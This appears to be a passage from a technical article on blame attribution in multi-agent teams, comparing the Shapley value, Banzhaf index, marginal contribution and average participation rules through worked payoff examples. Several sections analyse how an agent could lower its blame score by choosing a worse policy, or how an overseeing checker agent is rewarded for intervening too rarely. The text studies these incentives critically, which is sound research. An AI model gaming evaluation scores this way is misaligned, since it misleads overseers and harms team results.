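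Suppose agent i adopts a new policy that raises the actual return by g but would lower the return by L if any one or more teammates had been corrected. Agent i's blame rises if the total weight on these hypothetical teams times L exceeds the weight on the actual team times g. For each team size, the weights determine how large L must be relative to g.

| Agents in the team | Weight of the actual team, Shapley | Weight of the actual team, Banzhaf | Blame rises if g is below (Shapley) | Blame rises if g is below (Banzhaf) |
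|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | L | L |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2L | 3L |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 4L | 15L |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/512 | 9L | 511L |

An agent in a team of five makes a change that raises the team's actual score by 3 but would lower the score by 1 if one or more teammates had improved. The agent's Shapley blame rises by 4/5 − 3/5 = 0.2, and its Banzhaf blame rises by 15/16 − 3/16 = 0.75.

These figures apply to an agent whose results depend on all its teammates. If only one teammate's correction would change how well i's policy works, the size of the rest of the team doesn't affect the weights. That teammate comes before i in half of all the orders of correction, and its coin comes up heads half the time, so the real and hypothetical situations each have weight 1/2 under both rules. With k such teammates, the real situation has weight 1/(k + 1) under the Shapley value and 1/2ᵏ under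 the Banzhaf index.

### A worse policy with a lower score

In the safe-action game, the policy with the least blame was also the best for the team. The following made-up example shows that this doesn't always hold. Agent 1 chooses between actions a and b, and the teammate plays 0 but could play 1.

| | Teammate plays 0 (actual) | Teammate plays 1 (corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 1 | 1 |
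| Agent 1 plays b | 0.5 | 2 |

Action a might be a plain report that any colleague can use, and action b an elaborate one that is more valuable to a skilled colleague but confuses everyone else. With its actual teammate, agent 1's best action is a.

If agent 1 plays a, the team earns 1 and Δ is 1. Neither agent could improve the result alone, but together they could gain 1, so each gets a Shapley blame of 0.5. If agent 1 plays b, the team earns 0.5 and Δ is 1.5. Correcting agent 1 alone would gain 0.5, while correcting the teammate, with or without agent 1, would gain 1.5. Agent 1's blame is then ½ · 0.5 + ½ · (1.5 − 1.5) = 0.25, and the teammate's is ½ · 1.5 + ½ · (1.5 − 0.5) = 1.25.

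Agent 1 has halved both the team's return and its own blame. The teammate gets two and a half times as much blame as before, though it has done nothing different. No policy of agent 1 has a lower score than b, even one that chooses at random between the two actions. A smarter agent or more thorough training would therefore make the outcome worse, because the agent would choose b over a more reliably. With two agents, the Banzhaf index gives the same scores.

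Agent 1 shifts blame here without any attack or deception, and an evaluator who checked every figure would find nothing wrong.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* argues that an agent can't increase its own Shapley share of credit by sabotaging others, because sabotage reduces the total to be divided. This reasoning doesn't carry over to blame, because an agent's share of blame can shrink while the total grows. In the example, the total grows from 1 to 1.5 while agent 1's part of it shrinks from a half to a sixth.

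A measure that considers only the actual team would avoid this problem. The simplest is the difference reward from multi-agent reinforcement learning, which is the team's result minus the result it would have had without the agent. The agent's conduct affects only the team's actual result, so it can raise the difference only by helping the team it is in. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that difference rewards and Shapley credit differ in how many counterfactuals they average over. Averaging gives the Shapley value its fairness properties, but it also lets hypothetical teams outweigh the real one. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) reports that averaging also weakened the signal in a team of language-model agents, because Shapley-style credit diluted the credit for decisive moves. However, the groups in that paper consist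 of the agents present rather than corrected ones.

### An agent that may override its partner

Triantafyllou and colleagues also looked for the problem in a task with many steps. Two agents jointly control one actor, which starts at the top or left edge of an eight-by-eight grid and has to reach the opposite corner. The actor loses 0.01 points for an ordinary cell, 0.02 for a slightly worse one and 0.5 for a dangerous one, and gains 1 point for reaching the goal. Agent A₁ chooses the actor's direction. Agent A₂ can override that choice at each step, and the actor then makes the move that would be best if it had a single competent controller. Each override loses the actor an extra 0.05 points.

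A₁ follows the best policy for the grid with probability α = 0.4. Otherwise it follows its own policy, a mix of the best policy and one that treats bad cells as ordinary. A₂'s role is to override A₁ when a mistake would lower the return more than the override would. A₂ knows A₁'s own policy but uses an estimate, α′, of the probability that A₁ follows the best one. It chooses its overrides to maximise the return, assuming α′ is correct.

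Varying α′ changes how accurately A₂ models A₁ without changing A₁ itself. When α′ equals α, the model is correct and A₂'s policy earns the team the highest return A₂ can achieve with this A₁. Performance monotonicity therefore requires A₂ to receive its lowest blame when α′ equals α. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index violate this requirement, so A₂ could reduce its blame by acting on a false belief about A₁. Two other rules in the experiment, marginal contribution and average participation, do give A₂ its lowest blame when its model is correct.

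The formula for V_S suggests why. With two agents, half the weight in A₂'s average belongs to the actual A₁ and half to a corrected A₁. The paper's appendix notes that A₁'s best policies don't depend on what A₂ does, so a corrected A₁ simply takes the best route. Overriding it changes nothing about the route and costs 0.05 each time. A₂'s blame is therefore

β₂ = constant − ½ J(πᵇ) + ½ K,

where K is the expected discounted cost of the overrides that A₂ would make beside a partner that needed none. Half of A₂'s score concerns a situation in which every intervention is a waste.

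A rough calculation with the paper's costs illustrates the effect. Suppose the actor reaches a cell whichever policy A₁ follows, and from there the uncorrected A₁ would move into a dangerous cell with probability p and an ordinary one otherwise. Ignoring discounting and later events, an override saves the team 0.49p on average and costs 0.05, so it is worthwhile if p is above about 10%. If A₁'s policy is corrected, the same override saves nothing and still costs 0.05. Shapley blame averages the two cases, so the override lowers A₂'s blame only if 0.49p exceeds 0.10, or p is above about 20%. At a risk of 15%, overriding A₁ therefore helps the team but raises A₂'s blame.

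By this reasoning, an A₂ that overrates its partner and so intervenes too rarely should be able to receive less Shapley blame than one that judges its partner correctly. The same applies to any agent whose job is to catch other agents' errors. A checker that rereads every page gets Shapley blame for the time it would waste if paired with a careful worker, even if its actual worker has always been sloppy.

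The experiment shows that the incentive exists in a sequential task, even without a specially constructed payoff table. It didn't test whether agents follow the incentive, because A₂ always maximised its estimate of the team's return and never tried to lower its blame. The researchers only scored the resulting policies. The task is also small, with two agents and 64 cells, and the partner's errors have a simple form.

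### Should an agent get less blame for doing its part in an ideal team?

Agent 1 might defend action b as what a good team would need. The best possible result, 2, requires action b from agent 1 and action 1 from the teammate. Agent 1 did its part and the teammate didn't, so perhaps the teammate should get most of the blame, as it does under the Shapley value.

Moral philosophers have taken reasons of this kind seriously. *Pattern-Based Reasons and Disaster* describes the view that people have what Christopher Woodard calls pattern-based reasons, as well as act-based ones. If it would be ideal for us to elect a certain candidate, that may give each of us some reason to vote for her, even though a single vote makes no significant difference. On this view, an agent's conduct has some merit as part of a good joint pattern, whatever it achieves by itself.

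The defence is hard to reject if we change the example so that b earns 1 beside the actual teammate instead of 0.5, and still earns 2 beside a corrected one. Action b then earns the team as much as a does now, and more if the teammate improves. The Shapley value gives agent 1 a blame of 0.5 for a and 0 for b. Performance monotonicity does not allow this difference, because both actions currently earn the same return. Most people would probably prefer the Shapley value's assignment here, and a rule that used readiness for better teammates only to break ties would not harm the team.

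The defence also has some force in the original example if the score is meant to direct repairs. When agent 1 plays b, a designer can raise the return from 0.5 to 2 by correcting the teammate alone, and the teammate's score, 1.25, reflects this. When agent 1 plays a, the designer has to change both agents to reach 2, and both score 0.5. In the safe-action game, once agent 1 has played 1, only changing agent 1 can help, and it gets all the blame. The scores are sensible guides to where a repair would help in all these cases, but they create bad incentives when the agent or its developer treats them as a target.

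But doing one's part in the best plan is bad advice when the others aren't doing theirs. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) describes two agents, Whiff and Poof, who can each push a button or not. The outcome is best if both push, second best if neither does, and worst if only one does. The essay *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains that, under Regan's theory, each agent should first find out who is willing and able to cooperate, and then do its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else behaves. If Poof has decided not to push, Whiff must recognise that Poof isn't willing to cooperate, and not push either.

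The Shapley value doesn't include the first of these steps. Suppose the outcome is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 3 if only one does, and that Poof doesn't push. If Whiff also refrains, the team gets 6 and Whiff's blame is 2. If Whiff pushes alone, the team gets only 3, but Whiff's blame falls to 1.5. If a lone push were worth nothing, Whiff's blame would be 2 for refraining and 3 for pushing, which would favour the right choice. So the incentive is correct when the harm to the actual team is large enough, but it fails when the harm is moderate.

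An agent can also do better and receive more Shapley blame when the team has more than one ideal plan. In the safe-action game, the team earns 2 if either agent plays 0 and the other plays 2. If both play 0, the team earns nothing, but each agent is following one of the ideal plans, and the team would have earned 2 if the other had played 2. If one agent switches to 1, the team earns 0.9, but that agent's Shapley blame rises because playing 1 is not part of any ideal plan.

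If A₂ misjudges A₁'s reliability, it does what seems best on the information it has, yet performance monotonicity allows it to receive more blame than if its estimate had been right. This is another consequence of judging by outcomes, and it may be unfair to an agent that had no way to learn how its partner behaves. The extra blame is useful when the agent could have observed its partner, because it gives the agent a reason to do so.

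Whether agent 1 should play a or b depends on the probability q that the teammate improves before the choice takes effect. Action a earns 1 and action b earns 0.5(1 − q) + 2q on average, so b is better for the team when q is above 1/3. A designer should therefore want b if they are about to replace the teammate, and a otherwise. An agent that minimises its Shapley blame plays b in both cases, because with two agents the formula gives a weight of 1/2 to the case where the teammate is corrected, whatever the value of q. An evaluator who wants agents to prepare for better colleagues can instead put the real value of q into the decision problem. The expected return then includes the value of preparing, and a performance-monotonic rule will favour b only when b is the better choice.

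## Why can the Banzhaf index assign more blame than there was failure?

The Banzhaf index creates the same bad incentives as the Shapley value. Another fault is that its scores don't always add up to the loss. In the example of the data fetcher and the two drafts, the team lost 12, but the scores added up to 15.

Suppose three reviewers with equal votes assess a report, and a manager withdraws it if at least two of them object. The report is wrong, all three approve it without reading it, and the team loses Δ. Correcting one reviewer changes nothing, while correcting any two saves the whole loss. A reviewer's two colleagues can form four groups, counting the empty one, and correcting the reviewer as well as the group makes the difference only for the two groups with exactly one colleague. Each reviewer's Banzhaf blame is therefore Δ/2, and the total is 1.5Δ. The Shapley value gives each reviewer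 Δ/3, for a total of Δ.

### One repair, several decisive agents

The Banzhaf index uses a coin toss for each agent to pick the group to correct, instead of correcting agents in some order. An agent is decisive if adding it to the group or removing it would change the result. If the coins pick two of the three reviewers, both are decisive, since leaving out either would undo the repair. If they pick one, the other two are decisive, since adding either would complete the repair. If they pick all three or none, nobody is decisive. Two reviewers are decisive in six of the eight outcomes and none are in the other two, so an average of 1.5 reviewers are decisive.

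For repairs that may recover only part of the loss, we can collect the terms of the Banzhaf formula group by group. Each Δ_T enters with a plus sign once for every member of T and with a minus sign once for every agent outside it, so

β₁ + … + βₙ = Σ (2|T| − n) · Δ_T / 2ⁿ⁻¹,

where the sum runs over all groups T. Groups that contain more than half the team raise the total, and smaller groups lower it. With the Shapley weights, the plus and minus terms cancel for every group except the whole team, which leaves Δ.

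### Majority repair is the worst case

No Δ_T can be below 0 or above Δ. The total is therefore largest when every group of more than half the team recovers everything and every smaller group recovers nothing, as with the reviewers. For an odd number n of agents, each agent is decisive when the group contains exactly half of the others, so

βᵢ = Δ · C(n−1, (n−1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m.

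| Agents | Banzhaf blame of each | Shapley blame of each | Banzhaf total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500Δ | 0.333Δ | 1.50Δ |
| 5 | 0.375Δ | 0.200Δ | 1.88Δ |
| 11 | 0.246Δ | 0.091Δ | 2.71Δ |
| 101 | 0.080Δ | 0.010Δ | 8.04Δ |

This is a known result in the mathematics of voting. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, proved that majority rule has the highest total among yes-or-no rules in which an extra vote in favour never changes the outcome from yes to no. He also proved that this total grows roughly as √(2n/π). *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games* (2018) gives the same maximum and order of growth. The sum over groups above extends the result to partial repairs.

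Each agent's score is an average gain, so it cannot exceed Δ. But the scores are not shares of a fixed total, and their sum can exceed Δ. Triantafyllou and colleagues also found this excess in a task with several steps, using a simulated four-agent team, when repair needed at least two agents.

### The index can also assign too little

In the sales-report example, the planner, the worker and the checker could each have prevented the failure alone. Each is therefore decisive only when neither of the others changes, which is one of the four possible cases. The Banzhaf index gives each agent Δ/4 and leaves a quarter of the loss unassigned. The total is the same if the repair needs all three, because each agent is then decisive only when both of the others change.

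If all n agents must change to make the repair, the total blame is n/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the loss, which is 31% for five agents and 2% for ten. O'Donnell's notes give a lower bound on the total. Let α be the fraction of groups that can make the repair or the fraction that can't, whichever is smaller. The total is at least 2α · log₂(1/α) times Δ, and it equals this bound when every agent must change. The total can therefore fall below Δ only if a random group succeeds much more or much less often than half the time. If exactly half of all groups succeed, the total is at least Δ, and it equals Δ only when one agent's correction alone determines whether the repair succeeds.

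For the same loss, the Banzhaf index can thus assign a team of ten a total blame of anywhere from about 0.02Δ to 2.46Δ, depending on which groups could have made the repair.

### Rescaling the scores

The obvious remedy is to multiply all the scores by one factor so that they add up to Δ. Textbooks on voting often define the index this way. Moravian University's *Calculating Power* counts how often each player is critical and divides by all players' total. In its example, three members have 6, 3 and 2 votes, and a motion needs 8 to pass. The largest member can win with either of the others, so the example has the same structure as the team with one data fetcher and two drafts. The counts are 3, 1 and 1, so the rescaled blame for the loss of 12 is 7.2, 2.4 and 2.4.

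Rescaling keeps symmetry and restores efficiency. But the rescaled scores in this example differ from the Shapley scores of 8, 2 and 2, and by Young's theorem only the Shapley value combines symmetry and efficiency with contribution monotonicity. Rescaling therefore violates contribution monotonicity, so an agent's blame can fall even when none of its marginal contributions do.

Rescaling can change an agent's blame even when its marginal contributions stay the same. Teams X and Y, used earlier to derive the Shapley scores, show this. Agent C has the same marginal contributions in both teams, so its unscaled Banzhaf score is 9 in each. In team Y, the scores total 27 for a loss of 24, so rescaling reduces C's score to 8. In team X, C's colleagues score 3 each, which makes the total 15 for a loss of 12, and rescaling reduces C's score to 7.2. The rescaled scores differ only because of how often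 C's colleagues are decisive.

Rescaling the scores to add up to Δ doesn't fix the incentives either. In a team of two, the Banzhaf scores already add up to Δ, so rescaling changes nothing, and the agent that switches to the safe action still gets more blame even though the result is better.

An evaluator could instead divide by the largest total possible for a team of that size, which is 1.5 for three agents. This makes the rule valid and preserves contribution monotonicity among teams of equal size, but it can leave part of the loss unexplained. The drafting team would get 6, 2 and 2, which leaves 2 of the 12 unassigned. In a team of 101 where only one agent erred, and correcting that agent would recover everything, the agent would get only an eighth of the blame.

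### When blame costs money

Triantafyllou and colleagues treat over-blaming as a fairness problem. How it affects behaviour depends on the penalties attached to the scores. The effects below are inferences from the formulas, not observations of real suppliers.

Suppose each reviewer comes from a different supplier, and each supplier pays the customer an amount equal to its agent's Banzhaf blame. The three suppliers then pay 1.5Δ in total for a loss of Δ. That is hard to justify to any of them, and the customer profits by Δ/2 from the failure, so it has little reason to prevent the next one.

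In this case, the Banzhaf index leads suppliers to pay for care exactly when the repair is worthwhile, even though it assigns excess blame. Let c be the cost of making one reviewer careful, and let the suppliers decide in turn, each comparing c with the blame that its agent would shed. The repair needs two careful reviewers, so it is worthwhile if c is below Δ/2. Under the Banzhaf index, each supplier sheds Δ/2 of blame by paying for care, so both pay whenever c is below that amount. Under the Shapley value, the first supplier sheds only Δ/3, so if c is 0.4Δ, no supplier pays first, even though the repair is worthwhile.

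With five reviewers the advantage disappears. The repair now needs three careful reviewers and is worthwhile if c is below Δ/3. The first two suppliers save 0.375Δ each under the Banzhaf index, but the third saves only 0.25Δ. If c is 0.35Δ, the repair isn't worthwhile, but two suppliers still pay for care. The third declines, so the wrong report still goes out. In a team of 101, the first supplier would spend up to 0.08Δ, about four times the cost at which the repair stops being worthwhile.

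Large teams may also become unattractive to suppliers. Suppose the loss equals the number of reviewers. A reviewer's Shapley blame is then 1 in a team of any size, but its Banzhaf blame is 1.5 in a team of three and about 8 in a team of 101. A supplier billed for its Banzhaf blame would have reason to stay out of a large team or ask for a higher fee.

Under-blaming, by contrast, reduces penalties, which Triantafyllou and colleagues warn can encourage bad behaviour. In a team of ten whose members must all change, a supplier's penalty would be Δ/512, which is unlikely to change anyone's conduct.

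### When only the ranking matters

A designer who has time to fix only one agent this month needs to know which agent ranks first, and multiplying every score by 1.5 doesn't change the ranking. Researchers in data valuation make the same defence. They score training examples by how much each one adds to a model's accuracy, often to find and discard bad examples. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, adopt an earlier argument that efficiency is inessential in data valuation, because accuracy isn't money and many uses need only the order of the scores.

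The defence works within one team but fails when someone compares agents from different teams. The Banzhaf index assigns 0.375Δ to a reviewer in a five-member majority vote, but only 0.0625Δ to an agent in a five-agent team whose members must all change. The Shapley value assigns 0.2Δ to both.

A ranking by Banzhaf scores can also differ from a ranking by Shapley scores, though never in a team of three. With three agents, the gap between the scores of i and j is

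½(Δ_i − Δ_j) + ½(Δ_{i,k} − Δ_{j,k})

under both rules, where k is the third agent. With four agents the order can change. Suppose that correcting A recovers 7, while correcting B recovers 10 but only if C or D changes too. The Shapley value puts A first, with 4.08 against 3.75 for B. The Banzhaf index puts B first, with 4.88 against 4.38, because it gives less weight to the case in which nobody else changes. A designer who can fix only one agent should fix A.

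The Banzhaf ranking has the advantage of resisting noise. Training a neural network involves random choices, so the same examples can produce models of different accuracy. Wang and Jia scored 20 images, five of them mislabeled, in five training runs that differed only in these random choices. The average rank correlation between runs, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation, was about 0.856 for the Banzhaf index and 0.038 for the Shapley value.

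Wang and Jia explain this with the safety margin. It applies to pairs of examples in which one adds more than the other by at least τ on average at every group size. The safety margin is the smallest total error in the groups' measured values that could reverse the order of some such pair. They prove that the Banzhaf index has the largest margin among all rules that keep Shapley's original conditions except efficiency. Errors affect the order most when they fall in the groups with the most weight. The Banzhaf index weights all groups equally, so no group's errors matter more than another's, while the Shapley value gives a lot of weight to the few very small and very large groups.

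The index also takes less computation to estimate. An evaluator can score every agent from the same random sample of groups. Each agent's score is the average value of the groups with it minus the average value of the groups without it. Wang and Jia show that no other rule in the class can be estimated this way.

Stable rankings were not always more accurate. When Wang and Jia used the scores to find mislabelled examples in 13 datasets, the Banzhaf index did better than the Shapley value on eight, equally well on one and worse on four. Some of the differences were within the noise. They note that their guarantee concerns the worst possible errors, which ordinary training noise may not resemble.

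Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) later tested whether the rankings also hold up when the measure of performance changes. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, they compared rankings based on accuracy with rankings based on the F1-score, another standard measure for classifiers. The Banzhaf rankings agreed with each other better than the Shapley rankings did on seven of eight datasets. On one of those seven, the correlation was 0.94 for Banzhaf and −0.19 for Shapley. On the eighth dataset, the Shapley rankings agreed better, with a correlation of 0.67 against 0.40 for Banzhaf. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) found that the Banzhaf ranks were much steadier than the Shapley ranks when the measure treated small groups differently. The two were about equally unstable when the researchers varied a cost ratio in the measure or applied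 transformations that preserved the order of its values. In blame attribution, the reward function plays the role of the performance measure, and an evaluator who picks a different one may blame a different agent under either rule.

The Banzhaf index's advantage in resisting noise depends on the size of the team. By Wang and Jia's formulas, the two rules have equal safety margins for three agents. For five agents, the margin is 2.8τ for the Banzhaf index and 2.4τ for the Shapley value, and for ten agents, it is 16τ and 5.8τ. Their experiments used image collections of 2,000 examples each, so the large gains in stability come from problems far bigger than a team of a planner, a worker and a checker.

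## Can any rule be complete, fair and reward improvement?

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no blame attribution rule can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. Changing the weights in the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index therefore cannot give either rule all four properties. A rule that rewards improvement, as performance monotonicity requires, must lack at least one of the other three.

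### The impossibility theorem

The safe-action game proves that no rule can satisfy symmetry, efficiency, invariance and performance monotonicity together. When both agents play 0, the team loses 2, and symmetry and efficiency require agent 1's blame to be 1. When agent 1 switches to the safe action, invariance and efficiency require its blame to be 1.1. Agent 1's blame therefore rises even though its switch raises the return, which violates performance monotonicity.

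The contradiction holds even without symmetry, so an evaluator cannot avoid it by favouring some agents over others. The payoffs treat both agents alike, so if the teammate had switched instead, it would have borne 1.1 alone. Performance monotonicity then requires each agent to bear at least 1.1 when both play 0. The total would be at least 2.2, but efficiency allows only 2.

Dropping any one of the other three properties makes a rule possible. The Shapley value works if performance monotonicity is dropped, and giving every agent zero works if efficiency is dropped. If invariance is dropped, an evaluator can give each of n agents an equal share of the loss, Δ/n. An agent that raises the return by g then lowers its own score by g/n, whatever its teammates are like. But the equal split also blames agents that had no influence. In the team with one data fetcher, two drafters and an agent D that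 chooses the font, D would get 3 of the loss of 12.

Enlarging the safe-action game to n agents shows how much efficiency a rule has to give up. The agents earn r if anyone plays the safe action, 2 if nobody does and at least one plays 2, and nothing if all play 0. A valid rule never assigns more than the loss, so when everyone plays 0, the scores add up to at most 2 and some agent has 2/n or less. If that agent switches to the safe action, performance monotonicity keeps its score at or below 2/n, and invariance gives everyone else zero. The total is then at most 2/n for a loss of 2 − r, or about 1/n of the loss when r is close to zero. In a team of ten, any valid rule that satisfies performance monotonicity and invariance must sometimes leave about nine tenths of the loss unassigned.

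### Holmstrom's theorem on teams

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) reached a similar impossibility result in economics much earlier, for teams whose members share what they produce and can each save effort at the others' expense. Suppose two partners can each do a task that adds 10 to their output and takes effort worth 6 to the partner who does it. Both tasks are worth doing. The partners observe only the total output, and they divide all of it by a rule agreed beforehand. The rule must cut each partner's pay by at least 6 when output falls from 20 to 10, or that partner gains by shirking while the other works. Their combined pay must then fall by at least 12, but output falls by only 10.

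*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof for any number of agents who vary their effort continuously. At the most efficient effort levels, a small cut in effort benefits an agent by about as much as it reduces the team's output. Nobody can tell who made the cut, so a fall of ε in output must reduce everyone's pay by about ε to deter every agent from cutting effort. The total pay of n agents must then fall by about nε, but a rule that shares out exactly the output can reduce it by only ε.

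The remedy is to pay out less than the team produces. Suppose each partner gets 8 if output reaches 20 and nothing otherwise. A partner who shirks then saves 6 but loses 8, and when output does reach 20, 4 of it stays undistributed. Holmstrom concluded that a principal should administer such schemes, and that firms which partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships in this respect.

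The blame theorem that doesn't assume symmetry has the same form as the partnership result. In both, each agent's incentive sets a minimum for its share, and the minimums add up to more than the total available. They add up to 12 in the partnership, where the total is 10, and to 2.2 in the safe-action game, where the total is 2.

Neither theorem implies the other, though. Holmstrom's agents prefer to exert less effort and can hide how much they exert. In the blame setting, an agent gives up nothing by following a better policy, and the evaluator knows every policy. If effort were no burden, equal shares would give Holmstrom's partners an incentive to produce as much as possible, just as the equal split Δ/n does for blame. Invariance rules out the equal split for blame, but this fairness requirement plays no part in Holmstrom's theorem. His incentive requirement is also narrower, since it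 requires only that no agent gain by departing from the best joint effort, whereas performance monotonicity compares any two policies an agent might follow, including two bad ones.

Better information relaxes Holmstrom's result. Battaglini's *Joint Production in Teams* shows that exact sharing and efficient effort are generally compatible if output has enough separate dimensions. Under his condition, two dimensions are enough when three or more agents each choose a single level of effort. In the blame setting, the contradiction remains even though the evaluator already knows who did what.

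### The marginal contribution rule and difference rewards

The simplest alternative blames each agent for what it alone could have put right:

βᵢ = Δᵢ = max J(πᵢ′, πᵇ_rest) − J(πᵇ),

where the maximum runs over agent i's possible policies πᵢ′. The careless writer gets 8 and the careless checker 6. Agent i's actual policy has no effect on the maximum, so if i raises the return by g, its blame falls by exactly g. Performance monotonicity follows at once. The rule also has symmetry, invariance and contribution monotonicity.

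Researchers in multi-agent learning use the same idea when they train agents on difference rewards. As Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, explain, Wolpert and Tumer (2001) considered rewards of the form

Uᵢ = R(aᵢ, a_rest) − b(a_rest),

the team's reward minus a baseline b that depends only on what the others do. Subtracting the baseline cannot change the order in which Uᵢ ranks agent i's actions, so any action that is better for i is better for the team. Minus the marginal contribution has this form too. Its baseline is the best return that i could have earned beside its actual teammates.

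Other baselines give the same ranking. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Convolution Communication* (2020), the baseline is the reward the team would have earned if the agent had taken a fixed default action. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* likens its "wonderful life" utility to the change if the agent had never existed. Wolpert and Tumer themselves favoured the average reward if the agent redrew its action from its own policy, because this makes the agent's own effect easiest to learn. Only the marginal contribution rule's baseline gives a score we would call blame, one that is never negative and is zero exactly when the agent could not have done better given its teammates.

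The two fields also differ in what they hold fixed. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* gives no guarantee for its utility when removing an agent would change the rest of the system. Deshmukh and colleagues handle one such case, teams that act in a set order, with a baseline that depends only on earlier agents' actions and averages over later agents' possible responses. Blame for inefficiency avoids this problem because it holds the other agents' policies fixed, and the return already includes how those policies respond.

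One of the marginal contribution rule's two weaknesses is over-blaming. When both agents play 0 in the safe-action game, each could recover the whole loss of 2, so each gets a score of 2 and the scores add up to 4. With n such agents, the scores add up to n times the loss.

Dividing every score by n fixes this. No Δᵢ exceeds Δ, so n scores of Δᵢ/n cannot add up to more than Δ. The scores in any group S likewise add up to no more than Δ_S, so the scaled rule is rational as well as valid. It keeps the original rule's properties and lacks only efficiency. In the enlarged safe-action game, it assigns 1/n of the loss after the switch. When r is close to zero, no valid rule with invariance and performance monotonicity can guarantee a larger share.

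Scaling does not fix the rule's other weakness, which is that agents get no blame when two of them would have had to change together to prevent a loss. In the team with one data fetcher and two drafts, no single agent could have saved the report, so all three scores are zero although the team lost 12.

A familiar limit of aligned incentives is that a team can get stuck, because an agent has no reason to change its action unless that change alone helps. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) measures this problem by the price of anarchy, which compares the worst outcome from which no agent gains by changing its action alone with the best possible outcome. Rewarding agents for their marginal contributions gives the same price of anarchy as rewarding every agent with the whole team's result. In the games the paper studies, rewards designed to improve the price of anarchy can guarantee a better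 worst case, even though they match the team's interest less closely.

Performance monotonicity is partly responsible. Suppose A starts to fetch the right data while B and C remain careless. Both drafts are still bad and the return stays at zero, so every performance-monotonic rule must leave A's blame unchanged, even though A has now done everything it can. The Shapley value lowers A's blame from 8 to 0 and splits the 12 between B and C. It rewards the first step of a repair, which no performance-monotonic rule can do when that step alone doesn't raise the return.

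### Max-efficient rationality

B's complaint about its Shapley score was that its own care would not have saved the report. Max-efficient rationality accepts all complaints of this kind and then assigns as much blame as it still can. It is a linear program, a problem of maximising a sum under limits on other sums:

maximise β₁ + … + βₙ, subject to Σ βᵢ ≤ Δ_S over the members i of each group S.

The limits for single agents already cap βᵢ at Δᵢ, so this rule assigns no blame to any agent that gets none under the marginal contribution rule. All three agents on the report team again get zero blame.

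The rule works well when each correction helps less the more agents have already been corrected. The Shapley scores then satisfy every limit, so the program can assign the entire loss. The writer and checker are an example, because careful work by one leaves fewer errors for the other. But the program has many solutions for them. The writer may get anything from 4 to 8, and the checker gets the rest of the 10. An evaluator needs another rule to choose among these solutions, and an arbitrary choice can break symmetry. In the grid experiment, Triantafyllou and colleagues always chose the solution that gave A₂ the most blame, and A₂'s scores then matched its marginal contributions.

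The rule is not performance-monotonic, however the choice is made. In the safe-action game it assigns the whole loss both before and after either agent switches, and it assigns no blame to an agent without influence, so the argument that led to 2.2 applies to it.

### Average participation

Triantafyllou and colleagues designed average participation to combine the marginal contribution rule's incentives with the Shapley value's attention to groups. An agent is pivotal if correcting it would improve the return of at least one group. An agent that is not pivotal gets zero, and a pivotal agent i gets

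βᵢ = 1/(2ⁿ − 1) · Σ Δ_T / p_T,

where the sum runs over all groups T that contain i, and p_T is the number of pivotal agents in T. In words, the pivotal members of each group share its marginal inefficiency equally, and the rule averages over the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups.

The writer and the checker form three groups, with marginal inefficiencies of 8 for the writer alone, 6 for the checker alone and 10 for both. The writer's blame is (8 + 10/2)/3 = 4.33 and the checker's is (6 + 10/2)/3 = 3.67. In the report team, A's blame is (12/2 + 12/2 + 12/3)/7 = 2.29, and B and C get (12/2 + 12/3)/7 = 1.43 each. Together the three agents are blamed for 5.14 of the 12, whereas the marginal contribution rule and max-efficient rationality assign them no blame.

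The total is always the average of Δ_S over the non-empty groups, a property that Triantafyllou and colleagues call average efficiency. No Δ_S exceeds Δ, so the rule is valid. They prove that it is the only rule that combines average efficiency, symmetry and invariance with two conditions on how blame may change between problems that have the same pivotal agents:

- If every group that contains an agent could gain at least as much in one problem as in the other, the agent's blame is at least as large there.
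- If the groups with one pivotal agent see a larger rise in marginal inefficiency than the matching groups with another, the first agent's blame rises by at least as much as the second's.

These conditions concern what the agent's groups could gain in total, whereas contribution monotonicity concerns what the agent adds to them.

The other properties do not require average efficiency. Dividing the whole loss equally among the pivotal agents also satisfies symmetry, invariance and both conditions, and it is fully efficient. But it would give A, B and C 4 each, without showing that every repair needs A. Average participation assigns less than half as much in total, but it gives A the largest share.

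### Why the new rule can still penalise improvement

Average participation satisfies performance monotonicity only when the same agents are pivotal under both policies. Each term Δ_T in agent i's score is the return after correcting T, which includes i, minus the actual return. If i raises the actual return by g, each term falls by g. When all n agents are pivotal before and after the change, i's blame falls by g/n.

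This fixes the worst of the Shapley value's failures. In the example of the plain report and the elaborate one, the Shapley value gave agent 1 less blame for the action that halved the return than for the better one. Under average participation, agent 1's blame is 0.17 for the better action and 0.42 for the worse one.

In the safe-action game the set of pivotal agents does change. The table gives agent 1's blame.

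| Rule | Both play 0 | Agent 1 plays safe, for a reward of 0.9 | Agent 1 plays safe, for a reward of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, Banzhaf index | 1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Marginal contribution | 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| Equal split | 1 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The higher return alone would lower agent 1's average participation score from 1 to 0.55. But the teammate is no longer pivotal, so agent 1 stops sharing the pair's marginal inefficiency with it, which adds 0.18 and brings the score to 0.73. If the safe reward is only 0.3, the higher return lowers the score by 0.15, but no longer sharing the inefficiency raises it by 0.28, so the score rises from 1 to 1.13. Switching to the safe action raises agent 1's blame under the Shapley value if the safe reward is below 1, and under average participation if it is below 0.5.

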